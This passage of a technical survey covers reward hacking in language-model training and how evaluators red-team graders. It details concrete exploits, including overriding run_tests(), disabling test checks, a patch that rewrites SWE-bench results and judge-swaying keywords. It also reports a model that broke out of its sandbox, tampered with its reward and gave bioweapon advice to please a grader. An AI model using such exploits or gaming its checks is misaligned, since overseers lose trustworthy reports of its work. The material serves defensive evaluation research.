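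The table shows how quickly the two cases separate as the penalty gets weaker. The exploit rate before training is 0.01% in both.

| Penalty β | Exploit rate if the policy starts by solving the task half the time | Exploit rate if it starts by solving the task once in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.027% |
| 0.2 | 0.020% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.020% | 68% |
| 0.05 | 0.020% | 99% |

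Measuring only the natural exploit rate would have shown no difference between these tasks. An evaluator also needs the rate of correct solutions, preferably for each task, because an average over easy and hard tasks can hide the dangerous ones.

The 99% describes an optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. The policy first has to find the exploit. There is a 90% chance that the grader accepts none of 1,000 rollouts on the hard task. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from that task. With a limited number of rollouts per task, the policy may not find a rare exploit on most of the tasks where that exploit could become the dominant behavior.

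### When one exploit works on many tasks

The share formula also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each output on each task independently, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all tasks. A correct program for one task is usually useless for the next, but a trick such as overwriting the tests may work on all of them. Each time the trick succeeds, the policy becomes more likely to use it on other tasks.

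A simple model shows how much this can change the result. Suppose the policy chooses between tampering with the tests, which always earns the reward, and working honestly, which succeeds with probability $h$. Suppose also that training can change only this choice, and cannot improve the honest work. If $s_0$ is the initial probability of tampering and $s^*$ the optimal one, the same maximisation gives

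$$\frac{s^*}{1 - s^*} = \frac{s_0}{1 - s_0}\; e^{(1-h)/\beta}$$

With $s_0 = 0.0001$ and $h = 0.5$, the policy's starting rates are nearly identical to those on the easier task above. But at $\beta = 0.05$ it tampers 69% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as $\beta$ shrinks, whereas the share formula gave 0.02%.

The share formula assumes that training can turn a failed honest attempt into a success as easily as into an exploit, while the second calculation assumes that training can only teach the policy to cheat more often. Real training falls somewhere in between. The tampering rate also depends heavily on how good the policy becomes at honest work. With $h = 0.95$ and the same penalty, the second calculation gives a rate of only 0.03%.

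### False accepts that did not spread

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) comes close to testing the share formula directly. The experiment used short Python exercises from MBPP, which has about three tests per exercise. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per exercise. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before the data existed.

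Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, for 400 steps on 250 exercises, using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Five runs used the original MBPP tests to set the reward. Another five used the extra tests instead, with everything else unchanged.

For each exercise, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model and recorded what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. If we take the extra tests as the truth, this fraction estimates $p_E/(p_E + p_C)$. Under the share formula, exercises with higher fractions should have more false accepts during training, and the share of false accepts among rewarded programs should not grow.

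Both predictions held. Across 216 exercises, the rank correlation between the audit and the share of programs rewarded during training that were false accepts was 0.80. That share averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance. On exercises the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

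The leak had little measurable effect on ability. Models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but on new exercises they scored only 0.20 points below the models trained with the extra tests. The 90% interval for that gap runs from −0.42 to 0.74 points. (About half of the false accepts turned out to be genuinely wrong programs. The others had causes such as defective extra tests or time limits, so the leak was smaller than the raw count suggests.)

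In 11.9% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, all the rewarded programs were false accepts, so wrong code got the whole positive advantage. Zhang still found no sign of the policy learning a trick. On the exercise with the largest persistent leak, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different. The untrained models had also produced the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training mostly selected errors that already existed. A program that mishandles an edge case in one exercise gives the policy little it could reuse on another.

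The result covers small models and short runs. Zhang extended training to 800 steps with two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, and again found no growth. But the test on the Llama model was weak, because it would have missed a rise of about four percentage points roughly 63% of the time.

Small samples also limited the audit. For each of the three models, the audit found no false accepts on one exercise where more than half of the programs rewarded in training were false accepts. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these exercises only one to four times out of 16, so each finding of zero was based on very few programs.

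### A loophole that took over within 100 steps

Training on LeetCode programming problems with a different kind of flaw had a very different result. The grader checked solutions by calling a function named `run_tests()`. Because of how the grader loaded the code, a submission could define its own `run_tests()` and replace the real tests. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not this possibility.

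Before training, Qwen3-4B used the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its rollouts. At that rate, a sample of 300 rollouts has a 76% chance of containing no attempts. Researchers then trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps in groups of 16, and in every run, exploits outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. If the stated batch size of 256 counts individual rollouts, the first 80 steps included about 20,000 rollouts, and at the starting rate only about 18 of them would have contained an attempt.

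After training, the model exploited the grader on 79% of the evaluation problems. On another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still defined its own test function. The function's name varied in this evaluation, so the model had learned more than to write `run_tests`. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole had an exploit rate of about 0%. This control makes the cause much clearer than in the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which differed in all of their later training.

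The 14% also helps to explain how the exploit could spread. A rollout that solves the problem but needlessly replaces the tests earns the full reward, so training reinforces the replacement along with the solution. The model can therefore learn to replace tests on problems it can solve, and then do the same on problems it can't. In some runs, correct solutions with replaced tests became less common towards the end, and exploits without a correct solution took their place, so the model was losing some of its ability to solve the problems honestly.

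In another version of the experiment, the researchers excluded every successful exploit from the training updates. The exploit rate still reached 0.9%, and the rate of replacing the tests continued to increase. The researchers suggest that reinforcing related behaviour can promote an exploit indirectly. If so, counting how often the full exploit occurs during training may underestimate the risk, because a harmless precursor can be much more common.

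### The starting policy and its earlier training

A small amount of cheating in earlier training data can also make an exploit easier to learn. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can change both the file for its solution and the file containing the tests. The reward depends on whether the tests pass, while a separate check, hidden from the model, determines whether the expression is right.

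Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit its loophole. The other six became better at the arithmetic, though the loophole was open to them too.

They then collected about 16,000 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, and fine-tuned the six resistant models on them before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the solutions cheated, usually because o4-mini had failed to find an honest answer. The fine-tuned models all began reinforcement learning with exploit rates near zero. Within 100 steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had begun to exploit the tests, and their rates in the final evaluation were above 96%. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Qwen3-4B and Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20%.

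An evaluator who checked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B just before reinforcement learning would therefore have found exploit rates near zero in both, and could not have predicted from those rates how much the models would differ after training.

For some models, the final exploit rate depended on the number of bad examples. Khalifa and colleagues repeated the test on three small models with 2,000 training examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Llama-3.2-3B now reached an exploit rate of about 80% in all three conditions, and got there sooner with more bad examples. The two Qwen models in this test reached about 19% and 40% with 5% bad examples, and 45–52% with 10% or 20%.

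The earlier training also affected which exploit became dominant. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, left the test file untouched and changed the target number to one it could reach. Both exploits earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor either. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever the starting policy is most likely to find.

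Training does not always make an available exploit common. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to exploit vulnerable graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. The study used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with a grader vulnerable to it, along with a secure grader for comparison. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. EleutherAI tried many training set-ups, mainly with the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3.

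In one typical run, the gap between the vulnerable and the secure reward rose about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the outputs that contributed to the gap were genuine but faulty attempts at a correct program that had passed weak tests, much like the false accepts in Zhang's experiment.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b both found about 35% of them. Without that request, gpt-oss still exploited about 25% of the cases, while Qwen fell below 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low rate of unprompted exploitation is also why its Qwen models learned so slowly in reinforcement learning.

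Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite `run_tests()` within 100 steps, while larger models from the same family hardly learned EleutherAI's exploits. A plausible reason is that the LeetCode loophole was identical on every problem, so each success helped with all the others. EleutherAI spread its problems over many types of exploit, and success with one type helps little with another unless the model generalises from it. No one has tested this explanation by varying only the number of exploit types, and the two experiments also differed in their prompts, problems and training settings.

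### Why random errors are less dangerous than repeatable ones

A grader that makes many random errors can be safer to train on than one that makes a few errors consistently. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones, choosing at random each time. The average reward is $1 - \rho^-$ for a correct output and $\rho^+$ for a wrong one. The difference between them is

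$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

As long as $J$ is positive, correct outputs earn more reward on average, and the errors mainly weaken the signal. With both error rates at 10%, the correct leap-year program earns the reward in 90% of attempts, while the program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four earns it in 10%, so training will gradually move away from the incorrect program. But the original three unit tests accept that program every time, so more rollouts will never reveal a difference in reward between the two.

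Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with random errors redrawn during training. The average validation reward late in training was within one percentage point of that from clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two at 30%. They caution that their confidence intervals allow larger losses and that the results do not establish a general tolerance for noise. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4, where the theory predicted only slower learning.

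In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and repeatable grader errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer, and added errors to the grader. Moderate random noise delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy.

Repeatable false accepts did lasting damage. One faulty grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so almost all rollouts earned the reward and the policy had little left to learn from. The policy's accuracy improved up to that point, then levelled off.

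Other graders accepted any output that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then do mostly correct arithmetic, but accuracy again stopped improving too early. The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result when the word was "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the correct grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

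Both words earned the same reward, so the reward alone cannot explain why one was so much worse. "Certainly" can precede a correct calculation, but the code that came with "python" replaced the calculation. Egashira and colleagues found that even a very low initial rate of false accepts could end in collapse. A measured error rate of 1% is therefore of little use unless we also know whether the errors are repeatable and what the policy has to do to trigger them.

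The outcome also depended on how reliably the exploit worked. A word that triggered a false accept only half the time did not take over. As in the calculation for tampering and honest work, an exploit has to earn more reward than the alternatives the policy already has.

### Selection without training

Repeatable false accepts can also build up without any change to the model. In best-of-n sampling, the user draws $n$ outputs and keeps one with the highest reward. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a random choice among the accepted outputs, the probability of keeping an exploit is

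$$\left[1 - (1 - p_E - p_C)^n\right] \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_C}$$

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the grader accepts at least one output. It approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so the chance that the selected output is an exploit approaches $p_E/(p_E + p_C)$, the same limit as in training. On the hard task, where the policy exploits once in 10,000 attempts and succeeds honestly once in a million, the selected output is an exploit about 1% of the time with 100 samples, 63% with 10,000 and 99% with 100,000. On the easier task, the rate stays at 0.02% however many samples the user draws.

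More sampling makes it more likely that some output passes, but not that a passing output is correct. Zhang cites earlier work that found this limit in practice when programs were resampled until one passed. False accepts capped the accuracy of this method, and no amount of computing power could remove the cap. Zhang also cites a study in which best-of-n sampling reproduced the inflated scores that training against a language model judge had caused.

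Before training, an evaluator can run best-of-n with the starting policy and check the selected outputs with a better grader. This previews what training would select on each task separately. It reveals little about exploits that spread between tasks, because best-of-n starts from the same policy every time and carries nothing from one task to the next.

Selecting training data works in a similar way, but its effects do carry over to the next model. Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping every o4-mini solution that passed the tests. This kept solutions that had passed by cheating, and the next model learned from them.

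Developers can also select the harness around a model, which consists of its instructions, its tools and the program that runs it. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, had a language model propose changes to a harness and kept the versions that scored well, without changing the model's weights. They tested whether the resulting code worked and whether it resisted known attacks. When they selected for working code alone, security improved only slightly.

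This is weaker evidence than the training experiments, because selecting for working code did not make security collapse. Yu and colleagues found that better harnesses often improved both measures on their benchmarks. But they point out that a harness could raise its pass rate by relaxing a verification step, and selection based only on pass rate would keep that change for every later task.

### When cheating spreads beyond the training tasks

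If a policy can carry a trick from one programming problem to another, it might also learn a more general tendency to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on this question. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own training environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even through potentially harmful actions. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not go as far in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

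Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can cause this kind of behaviour. The comparison with the earlier version is evidence that the additional training caused it, but training another copy on repaired versions of the 80 environments would better isolate the effect of the exploits. Because Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, the result does not show how much cheating an ordinary mixture of environments would cause.

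According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the researchers nicknamed the model Hacker Opus and found that it behaved badly mostly on graded tasks. It behaved no worse than the regular model on tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but would comply if it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. An evaluator who tested such a model only in ordinary conversation could therefore miss what it had learned.

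Anthropic has seen a milder form of this spread in ordinary training. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic traced this habit to other environments whose prompts included a reviewer, so checking only the tasks where the notes appeared would not have revealed the source.

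## Attacking the grader with constructed exploits

An evaluator can tell a capable model to find an exploit instead of waiting for the policy to find one by chance. This is much cheaper. Rajan spent $1.43 in model fees to have Claude Sonnet 4 attack 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whereas lowering the upper bound on a natural exploit rate to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 rollouts.

### Setting up an attack

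The evaluator first decides what the attacker may see. A blind attacker sees only the task and its working environment, as the policy would in training. A hinted attacker also gets descriptions of exploits that have worked elsewhere, and a white-box attacker can read the grader's source code.

Testers must separately decide what the attacker is allowed to access and change. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set strict rules for BenchJack, their automated attacker. It must start the benchmark in the official way, with a default or minimal agent, and may use only the information and actions that a model would have in a real evaluation. Without such rules, an attacker could get full marks on any benchmark by editing the scoring program before the run, so its score would not be evidence of a flaw in the benchmark.

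It makes sense to use several attacking models, including one stronger than the policy, because training may make the policy stronger. The evaluator should also fix the number of attempts per task in advance and decide whether later attempts can learn from earlier ones. Learning from earlier attempts helps an attacker avoid dead ends, but the attempts are then no longer independent trials. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used three fresh attempts per task to measure attack success.

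Their attack prompt for command-line tasks tells the model that it is an authorised tester in a sandbox and must pass the checks by a shortcut. If a thorough search finds no shortcut, the model must stop and report that instead of completing the task honestly. This last instruction matters because strong models can often solve the tasks without cheating. The three models that Zeng and colleagues used as attackers earned the reward in 81% to 93% of attempts when the prompt asked for honest solutions. Models that refuse to cheat cause a different problem, because a refusal looks like a failed attack but isn't evidence about the grader.

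The evaluator should keep every submission, including the failures, so that other people can recheck what counted as an exploit and replay old attacks on a changed grader. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) published 3,632 successful attacks on command-line tasks and 2,352 honest solutions. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), the collection also has a folder for attacks that earned nothing or turned into honest solutions. The evaluator should also keep the model's reasoning, because it helps identify hacks. In *Terminal Wrench*, a judging model scored how suspicious each run looked. It ranked a random hack above a random honest run 97% of the time when it could see the reasoning, and 92% of the time when it couldn't.

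An attacker's success rate is worth reporting both per attempt and per task. Suppose an attacker makes three attempts on each of ten tasks. It succeeds every time on two tasks, once each on three others, and never on the remaining five. Its success rate is 30% per attempt (9/30) and 50% per task (5/10). The per-task rate shows what share of the tasks need repair, and the per-attempt rate shows how hard the exploits were to find.

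### What the exploits look like

The simplest exploits, like the two-year list, handle only the tested inputs. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack newer coding benchmarks, one submission that was supposed to rewrite database queries was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

In other exploits, the agent copies the answer from material the designer left accessible. One task asked for the text hidden by a cipher, but the designer had taken that text from sentences the agent could read. This also happens without an attacker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents in a commercial system that read stored answer keys and passed 100% of their test cases, when their true pass rate was 68%.

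An attacker can also ignore the task and interfere with the grading. The original SWE-bench runs its tests in the same software container as the submitted patch and accepts the results without verifying them. Wang and colleagues showed that a patch could include a nine-line file that changed every test result to a pass.

Finally, a grader may check only for a sign that the work was done. Zeng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to write a script to copy a disk image. The agent's script instead gave the same file a second name, and it passed because the grader checked only that the new file existed and had identical contents. Another task required a program to monitor disk health. The agent's program ignored the diagnostic data and reported each disk as healthy or failing based on its name.

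One task can have several of these weaknesses. In a task that required a virtual display with three resolutions, agents passed by faking the installed software, the running display process, or the tool that lists the resolutions. Blocking one of these exploits would have left the other two available.

Wang and colleagues sort the underlying flaws into eight classes, which also include text that sways a judging model and permissions the agent does not need. They found that most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. A table of tested queries works on only one task, while a way to rewrite test results works on every task graded by the same program. Exploits that work on many tasks are more dangerous in training because they can spread from one task to another, as the `run_tests()` exploit did.

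### Access to the grader

Zeng and colleagues measured how much access matters on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. The table gives the success rates before any repairs. Each cell shows the rate per attempt, followed in brackets by the share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts.

| Attacker | Blind | Hinted | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% (37.3%) | 23.2% (46.1%) | 83.3% (95.1%) |
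| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% (68.6%) | 88.2% (99.0%) | 82.4% (98.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% (87.3%) | 95.4% (100.0%) | 99.3% (100.0%) |

In the blind condition, which Zeng and colleagues call "unhinted", the prompt told the models to earn the reward by cheating and left out only the exploit descriptions and the source code. The rates therefore do not measure how often models cheat spontaneously. They also do not measure how common weak graders are, because Zeng and colleagues had chosen tasks that a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could both solve and hack.

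Gemini, the weakest attacker, benefited most from reading the source. Its success rate per attempt rose by 60 percentage points, and it did better with the source than Opus 5 did without it. Extra access can partly make up for less ability, which is useful to an evaluator who worries about future models but has only current ones.

Hints were less reliable. The eight hints described publicly documented ways to interfere with the grading. They doubled the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal Bench but did not raise Gemini's rate per attempt. On 155 tasks from SETA, a large set of automatically generated command-line tasks, they cut Gemini's rate from 71.2% to 37.8%. Perhaps Gemini focused on exploits it could not carry out and neglected easier ones, though Zeng and colleagues did not test this. The same hints raised Opus 5's rate from 90.1% to 98.7%. An evaluator who wants to know which tasks are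 hackable should therefore run blind, hinted and white-box attacks, and count a task as hackable if any of them succeeds.

A reasonable objection to white-box attacks is that they may find exploits the policy would never reach, because a policy in training usually cannot read the grader. Suppose a programmer left a debugging feature in a grader that gives full reward to any output containing a certain 20-letter code. A white-box attacker would find it at once. A policy guessing letters at random would have about one chance in 2 × 10^28 on each try, so it would almost certainly never use this exploit in training, even though the grader is hackable.

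Most exploits, however, do not depend on a secret. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* gives an example from KernelBench, where the task is to write faster programs for graphics processors. The grader divides the running time of a reference program by that of the submission. An attacker that had read the source made the reference program do extra work, and the grader reported a 93,862-fold speedup. White-box attackers used this kind of exploit twice, while none of 49 blind attempts did. But a blind agent could have thought of it, since it only had to realise that slowing the reference program would also raise the score. The formula for a count of zero gives an upper limit of 5.9% on the success rate per blind attempt, and training could involve far more than 49 attempts.

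A white-box success proves that the exploit exists, but the evaluator still has to ask how a policy might reach it without seeing the grader's source code. The evaluator can run blind attackers on the same task and look at what the exploit requires. An output that a policy might produce by accident is a greater concern than one that needs a 20-letter code.

Showing the attacker part of the correct solution also raises the exploit rate. In Rajan's main attacks on SWE-bench Verified, the attacker saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix, labelled as the answer it must not give. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 57.8% of tasks on average with this excerpt and 32.0% without it, partly because the attacker without the excerpt often submitted the correct fix, which does not count as an exploit. A policy in training would not have the excerpt, so the 32.0% rate is closer to its situation.

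### Stronger attackers and repeated attacks

Rajan compared Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 as attackers, keeping everything else the same. Each model received a bug report, the tests that the fix had to pass and an excerpt from the correct fix. It could propose up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran only those for which the model rated its confidence at least 7 out of 10. A task counted as hackable if any of these patches passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on at least one input.

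Sonnet 4 hacked 11 of the 49 tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 in its first run. The 49 tasks come from only two of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified, so neither figure is a good estimate for the whole benchmark. But the comparison shows that an audit can quickly go out of date. An evaluator who repaired only the 11 tasks that Sonnet 4 hacked would have left at least 17 open to Sonnet 5.5.

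Repeating the attack also found more hackable tasks. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs but 35 different tasks in total, so each run missed 6 or 7 tasks that the same attacker could hack. Rajan reports that 29 tasks were hackable in at least two runs, which means that 6 were hacked in only one. Since the three totals add up to 85, 8 tasks must have been hacked in exactly two runs and 21 in all three.

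As with ordinary rollouts, an attacker that hacks a task with probability $q$ on each independent attempt fails in all $k$ attempts with probability $(1-q)^k$. For $q = 0.2$, the attacker finds no exploit 51% of the time with three attempts and 11% of the time with ten. It takes 14 attempts to bring this chance below 5%.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average rate for a whole benchmark gives the wrong answer. Suppose 50 tasks have $q = 0.9$ and another 50 have $q = 0.05$. Three attempts per task would succeed on almost all of the easy tasks but only about seven of the hard ones, or 57 in total. Putting the average success rate per attempt, 47.5%, into the formula would give about 86. Even ten attempts per task would succeed on only about 70.

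The same thing happened in the Terminal Bench experiments. Gemini's blind success rate was 23.2% per attempt. If every task were equally hard, we would expect it to succeed at least once in three attempts on 54.7% of tasks. It did so on 37.3%, because its successes were concentrated on the easier tasks. Many of the other tasks may have exploits that Gemini finds only rarely.

A task counts as hackable after one confirmed exploit, and further successes on it add little unless they use a different weakness. It is therefore better to use extra attempts on the tasks that have resisted attack than to divide them evenly among all tasks.

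### How many graders are vulnerable

Zeng and colleagues audited 1,860 command-line tasks from five collections. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attacked the tasks blind, with instructions to cheat. A judging model classified 409 of the tasks (22%) as hacked.

Other papers give different totals for what appears to be the same audit. The earlier paper on hacker-fixer loops counts 323 hackable tasks among 1,968, or 16%, and Bercovich and colleagues count 331. Both report the same 3,632 successful attacks as the paper with the 22% figure. That paper and the earlier hacker-fixer paper also agree on 238 hackable tasks from SETA, so they differ only on the Terminal Bench family, where the earlier paper counts 85 and the later one 171. The collections in that family overlap, and the papers probably handled the duplicates differently. The 22% figure is more recent, but the counts for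 individual benchmarks are very uncertain. On Terminal Bench 2.0, for example, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47.

Even the higher figure is probably too low for current models, because all three attackers are older than Opus 5 and none could read the graders. Bercovich and colleagues also note that the attackers mostly exploited weak checks in individual tasks rather than a flaw in the program that runs all the tasks.

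BenchJack looks for both kinds. It first reads the benchmark's code and maps the places where the grader handles anything an agent controls. It then compares the design with the eight classes of flaws and lists the likely problems. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark and revises it to earn the reward on as many tasks as possible. Wang and colleagues chose the score as the target because it is much easier to check than a claimed flaw.

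BenchJack attacked ten benchmarks with a total of about 8,600 tasks, covering skills such as programming, web browsing and computer use. It earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, its exploit worked on fewer than 90% of the tasks. The benchmarks' designers had mostly made the same mistakes, such as letting the agent and the grader share an environment, or trusting output that the agent could change.

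BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws, but not all of them are working exploits. Some only make an attack easier. Internet access, for example, is harmless if there is nothing useful to download. The number of hacked tasks also doesn't show how many repairs are needed. A single flaw that makes all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified exploitable might need only one repair, whereas 500 weak test suites would need 500.

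On SWE-bench Verified, the exploit rate depends heavily on the attack. BenchJack's exploit worked on nearly the whole benchmark, a far higher share than either model hacked in Rajan's sample. Rajan's attackers tried to write wrong patches that would pass the tests, whereas BenchJack changed the test results. None of these rates is an overall measure of how hackable the benchmark is.

More effort can also raise the figure. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Berkeley group behind BenchJack scored 73% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld in an earlier attack. BenchJack later scored above 90% on it.

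Newer benchmarks seem harder to hack, at least with quick attacks. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack four benchmarks released in 2026, usually with one blind and one white-box attempt per task. It hacked 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE, 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1, and 1 of 67 from Terminal-Bench-Science. All three hacks on the two Terminal-Bench benchmarks required the grader's source. These counts are lower bounds. On another 35 of the SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan could not determine whether it was correct.

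### Training a policy as the attacker

An attacker that works from a prompt is well suited to graders made of ordinary code, because it can read the code and reason about it. A learned reward model is harder to inspect. It is a neural network that developers train to score new responses, using pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Its code reveals little about what it rewards, because that depends on millions or billions of numerical weights.

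Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train a policy to do the attacking. They freeze the reward model and use reinforcement learning to change the attacker, which they call the Hacker. A second network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker learns to maximise

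$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_H$ is the Hacker and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. The KL penalty keeps its responses close to normal language, so it cannot win with gibberish that happens to score well. The middle term punishes exploits that the Auditor recognises. If the Auditor gives a response a 90% chance of being genuine, $\log A$ is only −0.11, but at 10% it is −2.30. Once the Auditor has learned to recognise an exploit, the Hacker has a reason to look for another.

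The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The good ones are responses that people preferred, after a check against a measure of the true goal. For the bad ones, Beigi and colleagues cannot simply take everything the Hacker writes, because some of it may be good. They compare each of its responses with the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt, and compute a suspicion score

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

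$G$ measures how far the Hacker's reward exceeds that of the preferred response, relative to the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ measures whether the Hacker's response and the preferred response differ from the rejected one in the same direction inside the reward model.

Suppose the rejected response scores 0.4, the preferred one 0.8 and the Hacker's 1.0. Then $G$ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If the Hacker's response improves on the rejected one in nearly the same direction as the preferred response, with $C = 0.9$, then $S$ is 0.05, but if it improves in a very different direction, with $C = 0.2$, then $S$ is 0.4. Responses with high $S$ are likely exploits, and the Auditor learns from them.

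The two networks then train against each other. After a warm-up period, the Auditor learns only while the Hacker is fooling it, so that it does not get too far ahead. Beigi and colleagues also save past exploits that the Auditor missed and mix them into its later training, so that it does not forget them as the Hacker finds new ones.

They tested the method on three known weaknesses of reward models: rewarding sycophancy (such as giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees), favoring long responses, and rewarding programs that game their tests. A Hacker trained on all three was sycophantic in 68.9% of cases, up from 36.2% before training, and gamed the tests in 59.7%, up from 4.2%.

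Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of reward produced similar rates, about 72% and 61%, so it was already an effective attack on these reward models. The Hacker was no better at producing these behaviours in large numbers, but it adds pressure to find exploits that a detector misses.

Training a Hacker to exploit one weakness also led it to exploit others. A Hacker trained only to game tests was sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, and one trained only on sycophancy gamed tests in 28.3%. This resembles the spread of cheating in Anthropic's experiment with 80 exploitable environments, so an attacker's behaviour outside its target area is worth checking.

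The reward gave almost no indication that a response was an exploit. Among the code responses that scored above 0.85, Beigi and colleagues counted 303 exploits and 2 genuine solutions. In a set of 500 exploits and 500 genuine responses, all with high scores, the average reward was 0.89 for the exploits and 0.91 for the genuine responses.

The method has narrower uses than a prompted attack because it requires access to the reward model's internal activations, and the reward model must stay fixed during the search. Beigi and colleagues also point out that it can miss errors in the preference data. If people consistently preferred a bad kind of response, that response would lie in the "right" direction and look genuine. The KL penalty also limits the search, and a policy trained for longer or with a weaker penalty could find exploits that the Hacker did not.

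### When the attack fails

Three failed attempts on one task are weak evidence that the attacker can't exploit it. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $q$, all three fail with probability $(1-q)^3$. This stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 63%, so the same attacker might still succeed in more than half of its attempts.

Failures on many tasks give a tighter bound, but on a different quantity. Rajan ran a more thorough attack on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Sonnet 5.5, working as an agent, had one attempt of up to an hour at each task. It had to work out how the grader operated, build an imitation of it and try at least three types of attack, but it could not read the tests or tamper with the grading. It hacked none of the 61 tasks it finished.

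If these were a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% upper bound on this attacker's success rate would be 4.8%. The bound applies only to Sonnet 5.5 making one attempt of up to an hour without access to the tests. In the quick white-box attacks, the same model had hacked one task on this benchmark by reading the grader's fixed random seed in the source code and using it to recreate data that was meant to be hidden.

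A report of a failed attack should therefore name the attacker and state what it could see and change, how many attempts it made, and how much time it had. Unlike "secure", "no exploit found by Sonnet 5.5 in one blind attempt of up to an hour" is a claim that someone else can check and improve on.

A failed attack also doesn't show that a grader rejects wrong work. Rajan used a simple program to corrupt the correct outputs and submit them. On four of the 61 tasks where the agent had failed, the grader gave full reward to outputs that were clearly wrong.

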